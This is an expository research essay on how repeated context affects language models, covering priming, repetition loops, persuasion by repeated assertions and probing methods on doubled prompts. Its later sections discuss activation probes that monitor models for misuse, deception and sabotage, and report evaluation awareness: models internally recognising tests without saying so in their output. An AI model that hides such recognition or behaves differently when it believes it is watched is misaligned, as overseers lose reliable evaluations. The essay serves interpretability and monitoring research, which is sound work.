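Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a chat assistant, also changes the effect of repetition. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) tested seven base models and eight instruction-tuned ones using repetition priming, a method from psychology that measures how much easier a word is to process the second time.

In one task, the models classified nouns as living or nonliving. Each noun appeared four times, with between 1 and 15 other words in between. The researchers measured the margin

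log P(correct) − log P(incorrect)

and how much it grew from the first appearance to the last. In the base models it grew by 5.0 to 6.9, however many words came in between. An increase of 5 multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 148. Most instruction-tuned models gained less, and in most of them the gain shrank as the gap got longer. In Mistral-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, repetition reduced the margin.

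Forty people did the same task with ten of the nouns. Their average response time fell from 648 to 539 milliseconds, and their accuracy rose from 92.3 to 97.1 percent. Like the instruction-tuned models, they benefited less after a longer gap, but repetition never made them worse. A sentence-completion task gave a similar overall pattern, except that repetition also helped all the instruction-tuned models.

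Ren and Wang interpret the base models' response as automatic reactivation of the word, but most of the effect depended on having an earlier answer to copy. The prompt contained the earlier answers, so when "tiger" came up again, a model could copy "living". When the researchers replaced those answers with dots, the base models' gain fell to 0.7 on average, about 15 percent of its original size.

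An experiment on attention heads supports the same conclusion. The researchers switched off the ten heads whose attention to earlier occurrences best predicted the gain. These heads may include induction heads. In the Llama 3 base model, the gain fell from 6.89 to 2.62, compared with 6.12 when random heads were switched off instead. In the instruction-tuned version, switching off the selected heads lowered the gain only from 2.05 to 1.97.

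With the answers replaced by dots, the instruction-tuned models did worse on repeated words, by 2.4 on average. The researchers suggest that further training may have taught them to avoid repetition in general. But the instruction-tuned models also received the task in a chat format, unlike the base models, so the format may explain some of the difference. Comparing checkpoints from different stages of one model's training, all with the same prompt format, would help separate the two causes.

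### Loops that sustain themselves

A model can also create the repetition itself. Each time it repeats a passage, it adds another copy to its context, which makes the next copy more likely. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of 16,000 ordinary sentences and had it always choose the most likely next token. The model started repeating itself in 82 percent of cases.

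They then compared two ways of producing the same loop. In the natural case, the model started looping while continuing a human-written text. In the induced case, the prompt contained only two copies of the repeated passage, and the model continued the pattern. The outputs were identical, but in the natural case the model gave the repeated tokens high probabilities from the start. In the induced case, the probabilities were low at first and rose sharply after a few copies.

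Individual attention heads also contributed differently in the two cases. Two heads supported the repeated tokens in both. In the natural case, these heads became fully active only once the context contained two copies of the passage, which suggests that something other than copying started the loop and copying then kept it going. A third head contributed strongly only in the natural case, and a fourth only in the induced case.

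This is reasonable evidence that more than one mechanism can sustain a loop, but the comparison isn't perfectly matched. The natural prompts included the text that had led the model into the loop, while the induced prompts omitted it. This missing context could explain the lower initial confidence. The researchers also estimated each head's contribution by decoding its output into tokens, but didn't switch heads off to see whether the loop would stop.

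### An answer asserted a thousand times

If a prompt asks a question and then states the same wrong answer over and over, will the model eventually give in? It would if each copy counted as new evidence. Let g be the score of the asserted answer minus the score of the model's original answer. If every copy added a fixed amount c to the starting difference g₀, then after N copies

g(N) = g₀ + cN

and for any positive c, the asserted answer would win in the end.

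Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* that the effect can't grow in this way. When a prompt has a question, a statement repeated N times and a fixed ending such as "Answer:", the representation at the ending converges to a finite limit in every layer as N grows, so g also converges. If g starts at −4 and converges to −1, the asserted answer becomes more likely but remains less likely than the original. If g converges to +1, the asserted answer becomes more likely than the original after enough copies.

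The theorem applies to a causal model that uses RoPE and no other information about position. The hidden states must stay bounded, the feed-forward and normalisation steps must not amplify small changes without limit, and the model must run without randomness. The theorem also assumes an infinite context window, which no real model has.

The representations settle because attention takes an average. In the first layer, all copies of the statement have the same keys and values and differ only in their distance from the ending. Under RoPE, each copy's score is a sum of waves in that distance:

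s(δ) = c₀ + Σ (αᵢ cos ωᵢδ + βᵢ sin ωᵢδ)

A single attention score keeps changing with the distance δ, but averages over many equally spaced distances approach fixed values, as the average height of a wave does over many cycles. The head's output is the ratio of two such averages, so it also approaches a fixed value. Late copies then enter the next layer with almost identical vectors, and the same argument applies there.

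In Hu and colleagues' proof, the text outside the repeated block receives a vanishing share of attention in the first layer, so late copies stop depending on the question in that layer and every later one. This seems to imply that if the question appears only before the block, the limit can depend on the repeated statement and the ending but not on the question, although Hu and colleagues say that it does depend on the question. The implication agrees with Yona and colleagues' theorem that a long enough run makes the earlier text irrelevant.

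A thousand copies may still be far from that limit. If an attention head's score for one word of the question is 10 higher than its score for each repeated token, that word gets as much weight as about 22,000 (e¹⁰) repeated tokens. The question can therefore affect the answer at any length a real model can process.

The researchers tested six open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on three sets of questions. At 1,000 copies, between 87 and 100 percent of the layers had settled by a loose criterion. By the strictest one, the share ranged from 34 to 95 percent.

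### Can the limit predict whether an answer will flip?

Hu and colleagues also estimated g in the limit and used its sign to predict whether the model would switch to the asserted answer. Average accuracy across the six models was between 80 and 86 percent, whether the switch was from right to wrong, from wrong to right or between two wrong answers.

These figures are less impressive than they look. To predict the model's answer after a given number of copies, the estimate uses hidden states from a run with that same number of copies. Some agreement is therefore built in, and the estimate doesn't forecast the effect of 1,000 copies from a short prompt.

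The reported scores also suggest that the tests contained few answers that the method correctly predicted would hold. Accuracy (A) counts such cases, but the F1 score ignores them. If there are none at all, the two are related by

F1 = 2A / (1 + A)

For Falcon3-7B at 500 copies, accuracy on switches between wrong answers is 96.1 percent. The formula F1 = 2a/(1 + a), where a is accuracy, then gives an F1 of 98.0, which matches the reported value. About three quarters of the paper's 54 pairs of scores fit this formula to within half a point. High accuracy in these cases mostly means that the method recognised flips, and is little evidence that it can identify answers that no amount of repetition will change.

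Qwen2.5-1.5B is the main exception, with weaker results. At 1,000 copies, the method predicted whether the model's answers would switch from right to wrong with 71.2 percent accuracy and an F1 of 59.7. A better test would include many answers that don't switch and use only the hidden states from a few copies to predict what happens after many.

### When another copy is worth adding

Averaging also explains why later copies matter less. If a head spreads its attention evenly over the copies so far, the newest copy receives half of it when there are two copies, a tenth when there are ten and 1 percent when there are a hundred. The second copy is also the first in which tokens can use information from words that come later in the text, and further copies can only refine that information. In the labelling tasks described earlier, the gains mostly levelled off at three to five copies.

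Another copy of a text can still help when the model has to continue the repeated pattern, or when the task needs several passes over a list. Once the token representations have nearly stopped changing, more copies have little effect. If repeating an assertion hasn't led the model to treat it as true by then, further repetition is unlikely to. Extra copies are most likely to do harm when they form a long run of one token, or when the model has to use a repeated word in a new sentence. The harm can begin after a few copies or only after several thousand, so a number that is safe for one model or task may not be safe for another.

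## Can repeated context be used to probe or audit what a model represents?

Two copies of a text are enough for studying what a model represents. The first copy holds the representations that the model forms in ordinary use, and the second holds the ones it can form when the whole text is available. A researcher can train a probe, a small classifier, on each copy and compare the results. But it is easy to confuse three different questions. For the word "bank" in "The bank was steep", they are:

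- Did the model represent the riverbank sense at "bank" when it processed the sentence once?
- Can the model represent that sense at "bank" when the whole sentence is available?
- Does the model's answer to a question about the sentence depend on that representation?

A probe on the second copy of a sentence shows only what the model can represent after seeing the whole sentence. To find out what the model represents when it reads the sentence once, the researcher has to probe the first copy. Its vectors are the same as in a single prompt because the causal mask stops them from attending to the second copy. Neither probe shows whether the model's answer depends on the information the probe finds. To test that, the researcher has to change the representation and see whether the answer changes.

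### A paired test

The cleanest version of the test uses pairs of sentences that begin identically and end differently, such as "The bank was steep" and "The bank was closed". The model receives each sentence twice, and the researcher records the vector at "bank" in both copies, at the same layer. The researcher then trains one probe to distinguish the riverbank from the lender using first-copy vectors, and another using second-copy vectors. Each copy needs its own probe because the two copies may store the sense in different directions. Both probes are then tested on new pairs.

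In the first copy, the two sentences of a pair have identical vectors at "bank". Any probe must give them the same label, so it gets one right and one wrong, for an accuracy of exactly 50 percent. Any other figure would mean a mistake in the setup, such as an instruction before the text that differs between the two senses.

If the second-copy probe does better, further runs can help to explain why:

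- Block every position after the first copy from attending to it, including any phrase between the copies that could pass information on. The marker at the start of the input should stay visible, because models often attend to it heavily.
- Put the words of the first copy in random order.
- Replace the first copy with a row of dots that has the same number of tokens.

A literature search found no study that trains a probe on both copies of a text and applies these controls. Liu and colleagues compared both copies on the Word-in-Context test, but with a similarity threshold instead of a trained probe. Kukić and colleagues trained the whole model to label the last copy, so the training may have created some of the information. The scratchpad probe in *Replay Before You Reply* has the closest set of controls, including dummy Latin text in normal and shuffled order, but it measures the model's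 answers.

### A worked example

Suppose the test gives these results. The numbers are invented:

| Vector at "bank" | Probe accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|
| First copy | 50% |
| Second copy | 85% |
| Second copy, blocked from attending to the first | 52% |
| Second copy, after a shuffled first copy | 70% |

The 35-point difference between the copies shows that the model can represent the sense of "bank" at that token once the whole sentence is available. Both sentences of a pair have the same words before "bank", so the gain must come from the words after it.

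With the block in place, accuracy falls by 33 points, so nearly all of the gain depends on attention to the first copy. The second "bank" can now attend only to text that is the same in both sentences. If the sentences also had the same number of tokens, the vectors would be identical and accuracy would be exactly 50 percent again. Accuracy is still two points above that, so some of the endings must differ in length, which changes the second copy's distance from the start of the input. The two points may come from that difference or from chance, since they amount to eight of the 400 test sentences, which is within the range of chance variation.

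The dots help because they preserve each sentence's length and leave attention working normally. A score near 52 would suggest that the block removed the sentence's information without otherwise damaging the model. The dots can't show whether extra computation on the sentence helps, because they come before its only copy and can't access it.

When the first copy is shuffled, accuracy is 18 points higher than in the blocked condition and 15 points lower than in the normal one. The 18-point gain comes from having the words available, regardless of their order, because a word like "steep" suggests a riverbank wherever it appears. The other 15 points seem to depend on word order, although shuffled text is unusual input and may disrupt the model more generally.

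This comparison would be sharper with pairs of sentences that contain the same words in a different order, such as "The bank by the steep road was closed" and "The bank by the closed road was steep." Only the order shows which sense of "bank" is meant, so a probe should score about 50 percent on such pairs after the words are shuffled. If it still scored 85 percent with the normal order, the representation of the second "bank" would have to contain some information about the sentence's structure.

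### Has the probe found the sense or a trace of "steep"?

Attention may copy some information about "steep" into the vector for the second "bank". A probe could learn to associate this information with the label "riverbank", even if the model never determined which sense of "bank" was meant. Testing the probe on endings that did not appear in its training data makes this shortcut harder to use, since the probe then has to generalise from "steep" and "muddy" to "grassy".

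Control tasks address the same problem. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by recognising words and memorising what goes with each. They defined selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

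and tested probes that label parts of speech, such as noun or verb, using the representations of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate, but the one with a hidden layer can memorise nearly anything, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. The most popular way to restrain such probes was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but it did not reliably help. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and hardly changed accuracy.

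For the paired test, the control would give each ending word one of two random labels, so "steep" and "closed" might share a label while "muddy" has the other. The test sentences for this control must reuse endings from training, because a probe can't predict a random label for a new word. If the second-copy probe learned these labels as well as it learned the senses, it would probably be recognising the endings.

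Hewitt and Liang also showed why comparing raw accuracies can mislead. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% to 96.6%), which suggests the first layer represents parts of speech better. But the control accuracies were 71.2% and 65.2%, so the first layer also made individual words easier to recognise, which alone could explain its lead. The same could happen with two copies of a text. Some attention heads bring information about a word's earlier occurrence into the second copy, which may make the word easier to recognise there. Researchers should therefore report control accuracy for both copies.

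*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because the best model for one is a pure memoriser, and because they bear little resemblance to language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it must keep one label in a control task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.48 percent on random labels, 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective of the probes tested, although a different test in the same paper had suggested the opposite.

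Another option is to measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule takes more bits, even if it is just as accurate. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) reports that this measure doesn't need the careful tuning that selectivity does. For the paired test, it could show that the sense takes fewer bits to extract from the second copy than from the first, even when both probes are equally accurate.

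### Position and length

The second copy comes later in the input than the first, and this can affect a probe. If the second copy starts at the same position for every sentence, position can't help the probe separate the senses, but the shift may still change all the vectors enough that a probe trained on the first copy fails on the second. If sentences with one of the senses tend to have longer endings, their second copies start later, and the probe can use position to predict the sense.

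Other probing studies have checked whether prompt length could explain their results. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicts from a model's hidden state whether the code it is about to write will pass its tests. Prompt length alone also predicted this better than chance. The probe's result held up after controlling for length, but it would have been hard to interpret without that control. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its probes with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens, and with random directions with the same statistics as the trained probe.

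*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) shows how hard it can be to isolate what a probe detects. The researchers trained probes to recover, from the last token's vector, how many times a word appears in a row, from 3 to 15. Every extra copy also lengthens the prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting position. They therefore trained other probes on lists of different words, which also vary in length. If both sets of probes did about equally well, that would suggest that the counting probes detect length, at least in part.

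A model may also mark a word as a repeat. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes a test for components that respond more strongly to a name's second occurrence than to its first, using sequences such as "John table Mary river John garden". A repeat signal that is the same whether "bank" means a riverbank or a lender wouldn't raise the accuracy of a probe trained within one copy, but it could still be the main difference a researcher finds when comparing the two copies directly. To check for such effects, the researcher can give each position a random label and see how well a probe learns it.

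### What a gain or a loss would mean

When later words determine a property, as "steep" does for "bank", a gain in the second copy mostly reflects the causal mask. The model couldn't have represented the sense at the first "bank", so the gain isn't evidence that it failed to understand the word. In natural text, the first copy may still do better than chance because the opening of a sentence often makes some endings more likely. *Future Lens* (2023) found that a single hidden state carries some information about tokens several places ahead, which is easiest to recover from the middle layers. Pairs of sentences with identical openings but different endings remove the first copy's advantage over chance.

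When earlier words already determine a property, a probe's gain on the second copy may not come from later words. In "The river bank was steep", "river" comes before "bank", so the sense of "bank" can already be determined in the first copy. If the probe still does better on the second copy, further processing may have made the sense clearer. But "steep" also supports that sense, so the researcher can rule out information from later words by letting each word in the second copy attend to the first copy only up to the same word.

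Even then, the model may have had the information all along in a form the probe could not use. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) looked for a digit that a model has to compute on the way to its answer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary probe given a single prompt found the digit 12 to 14 percent of the time, where chance was 10 percent. A probe that compared ten variants of the same question averaged 88 percent, so the digit was present. These data held only 77 distinct questions, but the paper reports that a wide gap remained even after training on thousands. Repetition could turn such information into a form that a simple probe can detect, without the model learning anything new about the text.

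If the probe does worse on the second copy, copying may have displaced the property, because the vector at the second "bank" is also used to predict "was". Results from Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, suggest which layers to check. They gave three models prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from March is" and altered the hidden states. Shifting the vector for "March" towards another month changed the predictions mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, while shifting the last token's vector towards another answer changed them mainly in the last third.

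If second copies follow the same pattern, the sense of "bank" should remain in the middle layers and weaken only near the final layer. A drop in probe accuracy at every layer would need another explanation. To test whether copying is the cause, the researcher could switch off the induction heads, which find and copy the next word, and train the probe again. If accuracy recovers, and switching off the same number of other heads doesn't have this effect, copying probably displaced the sense. If accuracy doesn't recover, the sense may still be in the vector in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

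### Decodable information and used information

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe found. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about future events in stories. A probe may recover an event before the model writes it, but this could reflect anticipation or information useful for the current word rather than a plan.

A property can also be easy to decode even when it barely changes the rest of the representation. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) trained classifiers to recognise which of five kinds of instruction came before a question. Across 14 models, average accuracy was 97.8 percent and never fell below 85 percent at any layer, with chance at 21 percent. But the overall arrangement of the representations hardly changed in many layers, especially with safety instructions. A small change in the right direction could still alter an answer,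 so the paper goes too far in concluding that the models encode safety instructions without changing how they compute.

The classifier's accuracy also needs a control task. The data combined 100 questions with only 19 instructions, so unless the researchers kept whole instructions out of training, the classifier could have memorised the kind of each instruction. It might then have learned a random grouping of the 19 instructions almost as well.

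Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by moving it from one run to another. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with the hidden states from a model's written reasoning. The researchers inserted the state from each reasoning token at the last position of a prompt that asked for only the answer, and recorded which states led the model to the correct answer. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, so any change in the answer had to come from the inserted state.

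The same method would work with repeated text. The researcher could give the model "The bank was steep" once, followed by a question that depends on the sense of "bank", and replace the vector for "bank" with the one from a second copy of the sentence. A more accurate answer would show that the model can use the richer representation. Using the vector from a second copy of "The bank was closed" instead should push the answer towards the lender. Ok and Lee followed similar logic in an experiment with multiple-choice options, which recovered part of the accuracy lost to a bad prompt order.

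A negative result would be harder to interpret. The answer position can attend to "steep" directly, so the model might answer without using the vector for "bank". Abhinandan and colleagues' attention knockouts show that such alternative routes matter, because the positions the answer depended on changed with the prompt order.

### Patchscopes

*Patchscopes* (2024) introduced a way to decode a hidden state by inserting it into another prompt and letting a model continue the text. The second prompt determines what kind of information comes out. Google Research's introduction to the method uses the prompt "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?" as an example. Each pair repeats whatever comes before the arrow, so when a researcher replaces the question mark with a hidden state, the model tends to continue with the word that the state represents.

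Unlike in a doubled prompt, the repeated words here are unrelated to the text under study and serve only to prompt the model to copy. The text under study can appear just once, in which case its hidden states contain no information from later words.

Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, used a prompt containing descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung so that the model would describe the next name. They took the vector for "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales" from each layer of a 40-layer model and inserted it at the end of that prompt. The descriptions showed that, within its first 20 layers, the model had usually identified who or what a name referred to.

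Patchscopes also compares its method with trained probes on eight tasks, such as finding a country's largest city. The method did better in the early layers on seven tasks, and probes did better in some later layers on four. But the scoring favoured the method, because an answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first 20 outputs for any layer where the vector was inserted.

Hussein and colleagues also got around the causal mask without repeating any text. Some models can correctly state that sushi comes from Japan and that Tokyo is Japan's largest city, but fail when asked for the largest city in sushi's country of origin. In that question, the words "largest city" come before the words that identify the country. The researchers took a hidden state from the end of the question and inserted it at an earlier position, which corrected some answers. Repeating the question would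 also let "largest city" in the second copy draw on those later words, but the model's attention, rather than the researchers, would determine what information is transferred.

A Patchscope could decode the vector for "bank" from each copy of a repeated sentence. It might describe a lender from the first copy and a riverbank from the second, without training data or a list of senses. The same controls would still be necessary, since the model that writes the description might add details that the vector doesn't contain. I found no published example of this comparison either.

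### Decoders trained to describe hidden states

More recent methods train a language model to describe hidden states in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models that receive hidden states at placeholder positions and an ordinary question about them. The training tasks include classifying the states, predicting the text around them, and answering questions about a hidden system prompt. In principle, a researcher could insert the vector for the second "bank" and ask which kind of bank it represents.

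A wrong answer from an activation oracle wouldn't prove that the hidden state lacks the information. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between what a hidden state contains and what an oracle can express about it, and describes blind spots for particular concepts in fine-tuned oracles. A correct answer can also mislead, because the oracle may base it on cues in a leading question rather than on the hidden state.

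 Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid questions altogether by training two models together. One turns a hidden state into a short written explanation, and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from that explanation alone. Training minimises the difference between the original state h and the rebuilt one:

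loss = average of ‖h − rebuilt h‖²

The rebuilt states captured 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the originals. The explanations often got specific details wrong, such as naming a king the text never mentioned, but were usually right about the general theme. A claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the explanations for several neighbouring tokens.

The researchers also checked whether the explanations describe something that affects the model's output. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse. They then converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's hidden state. The model's next line changed as intended in about half the attempts.

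This decoder could be difficult to use on a second copy because its initial training used summaries of the features that matter most for predicting the next token. In a second copy, the most important of these is that the text is repeating, so the explanations might be mostly about repetition, with little about the meaning of "bank". Claims that recur across tokens would also be weaker evidence than usual, since every token in the second copy can draw on the same first copy.

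### Detecting a prompt's intent at every token

Developers increasingly use probes to monitor models for misuse and deception, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes. A harmful purpose may become clear only at the end of a prompt, as in "Write a friendly message to my grandmother asking about her week, her garden and her bank password". If the prompt is repeated, the representation of every word in the second copy could reflect the purpose of the whole request.

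Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens and a probe scores the last ten 1 and the rest 0. The average is 0.05. If the prompt were repeated and all 200 tokens in the second copy scored 1, the average over that copy would be 1. But a monitor that uses the highest score already gets 1 from a single copy, and the last token can attend to the entire prompt without a second copy. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares several ways to combine token scores, including the average, the maximum and the last token's score. The simpler probes in *Telling FIBS* (2026), which detect sabotage and deception, use only the last token before the end of the turn.

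Researchers have other ways to capture the meaning of a whole prompt without processing a second copy. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. In one of the tests in EleutherAI's *Attention Probes*, this worked better than averaging across tokens but not clearly better than using the last token. Sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into separate features, have a similar problem with local information. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) report in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that these features are often tied to single tokens. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread first averaged the hidden states over a whole turn and found that the resulting features captured more of a conversation's general character.

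Repetition can also make it harder to find the words that reveal the intent. In a single copy, the score may jump at "password", so the auditor knows where to look. If every word in the second copy has a high score, the auditor can't use the scores to find that word. The second copy is more useful for seeing how the purpose of the request changes the representation of an earlier word, such as "friendly".

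### Finding abilities that one reading misses

Repetition is most useful when an auditor wants to know what a model can do. On the NameIndex list task, Claude 3 Haiku got about ten times as many answers right with two copies of the prompt as with one, by MacCormick's rough reading, so a single-copy evaluation would have seriously underestimated it. This would matter if the ability were dangerous, because any user can paste a prompt twice.

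This use doesn't require a probe or any theory about representations. The auditor runs the evaluation with one copy of the context and again with two, then reports the better result after allowing for the extra chance of a lucky score. A failure with two copies doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, since written reasoning, worked examples or further training might bring it out. The gains on newer models are mostly small outside list tasks, so repetition is easy to add to an evaluation but can't replace other methods.

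### A repeated prompt is a different input

The main objection to auditing with repeated text is that the model normally receives the prompt once, and a second copy gives it a chance to combine clues that it had not combined on the first reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a similar objection to asking a model follow-up questions about a conversation. The model may combine clues only when it answers the follow-up, so its answer can reveal a conclusion that played no part in the original response.

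They measured evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, by applying their decoder to 50 tokens from each response. They counted a response as aware if any of the decoder's explanations mentioned a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 percent of responses were aware, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the rate stayed the same or fell in every case. Repeating a prompt makes it less realistic, so repetition might make the model suspect a test when it otherwise would not.

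An auditor who finds a property in the second copy of a repeated prompt can test for it in a normal run, where the prompt appears once. The auditor can check the end of the prompt and the tokens of the answer, because those positions can attend to the whole prompt without repetition. If the property is there, and changing it changes the answer, the auditor has evidence about how the model works in ordinary use. If it appears only in the second copy, the repetition may have produced it.

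The objection matters less for a monitor used only to flag harmful prompts. The monitor could process a doubled prompt separately while the main model answers the original. It would need to be accurate on new prompts, but its representations would not have to match those the main model used to produce its answer. A match would be necessary to support a claim about what the model believed when it answered.

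Evaluation awareness would be a good first test of how much repeating a prompt by itself affects what a model represents. Researchers could take ordinary conversations with no sign of a test, present each in single and doubled form, and apply the same decoder to the answers. If measured awareness rose with the second copy, doubled prompts would not be a reliable way to measure it.
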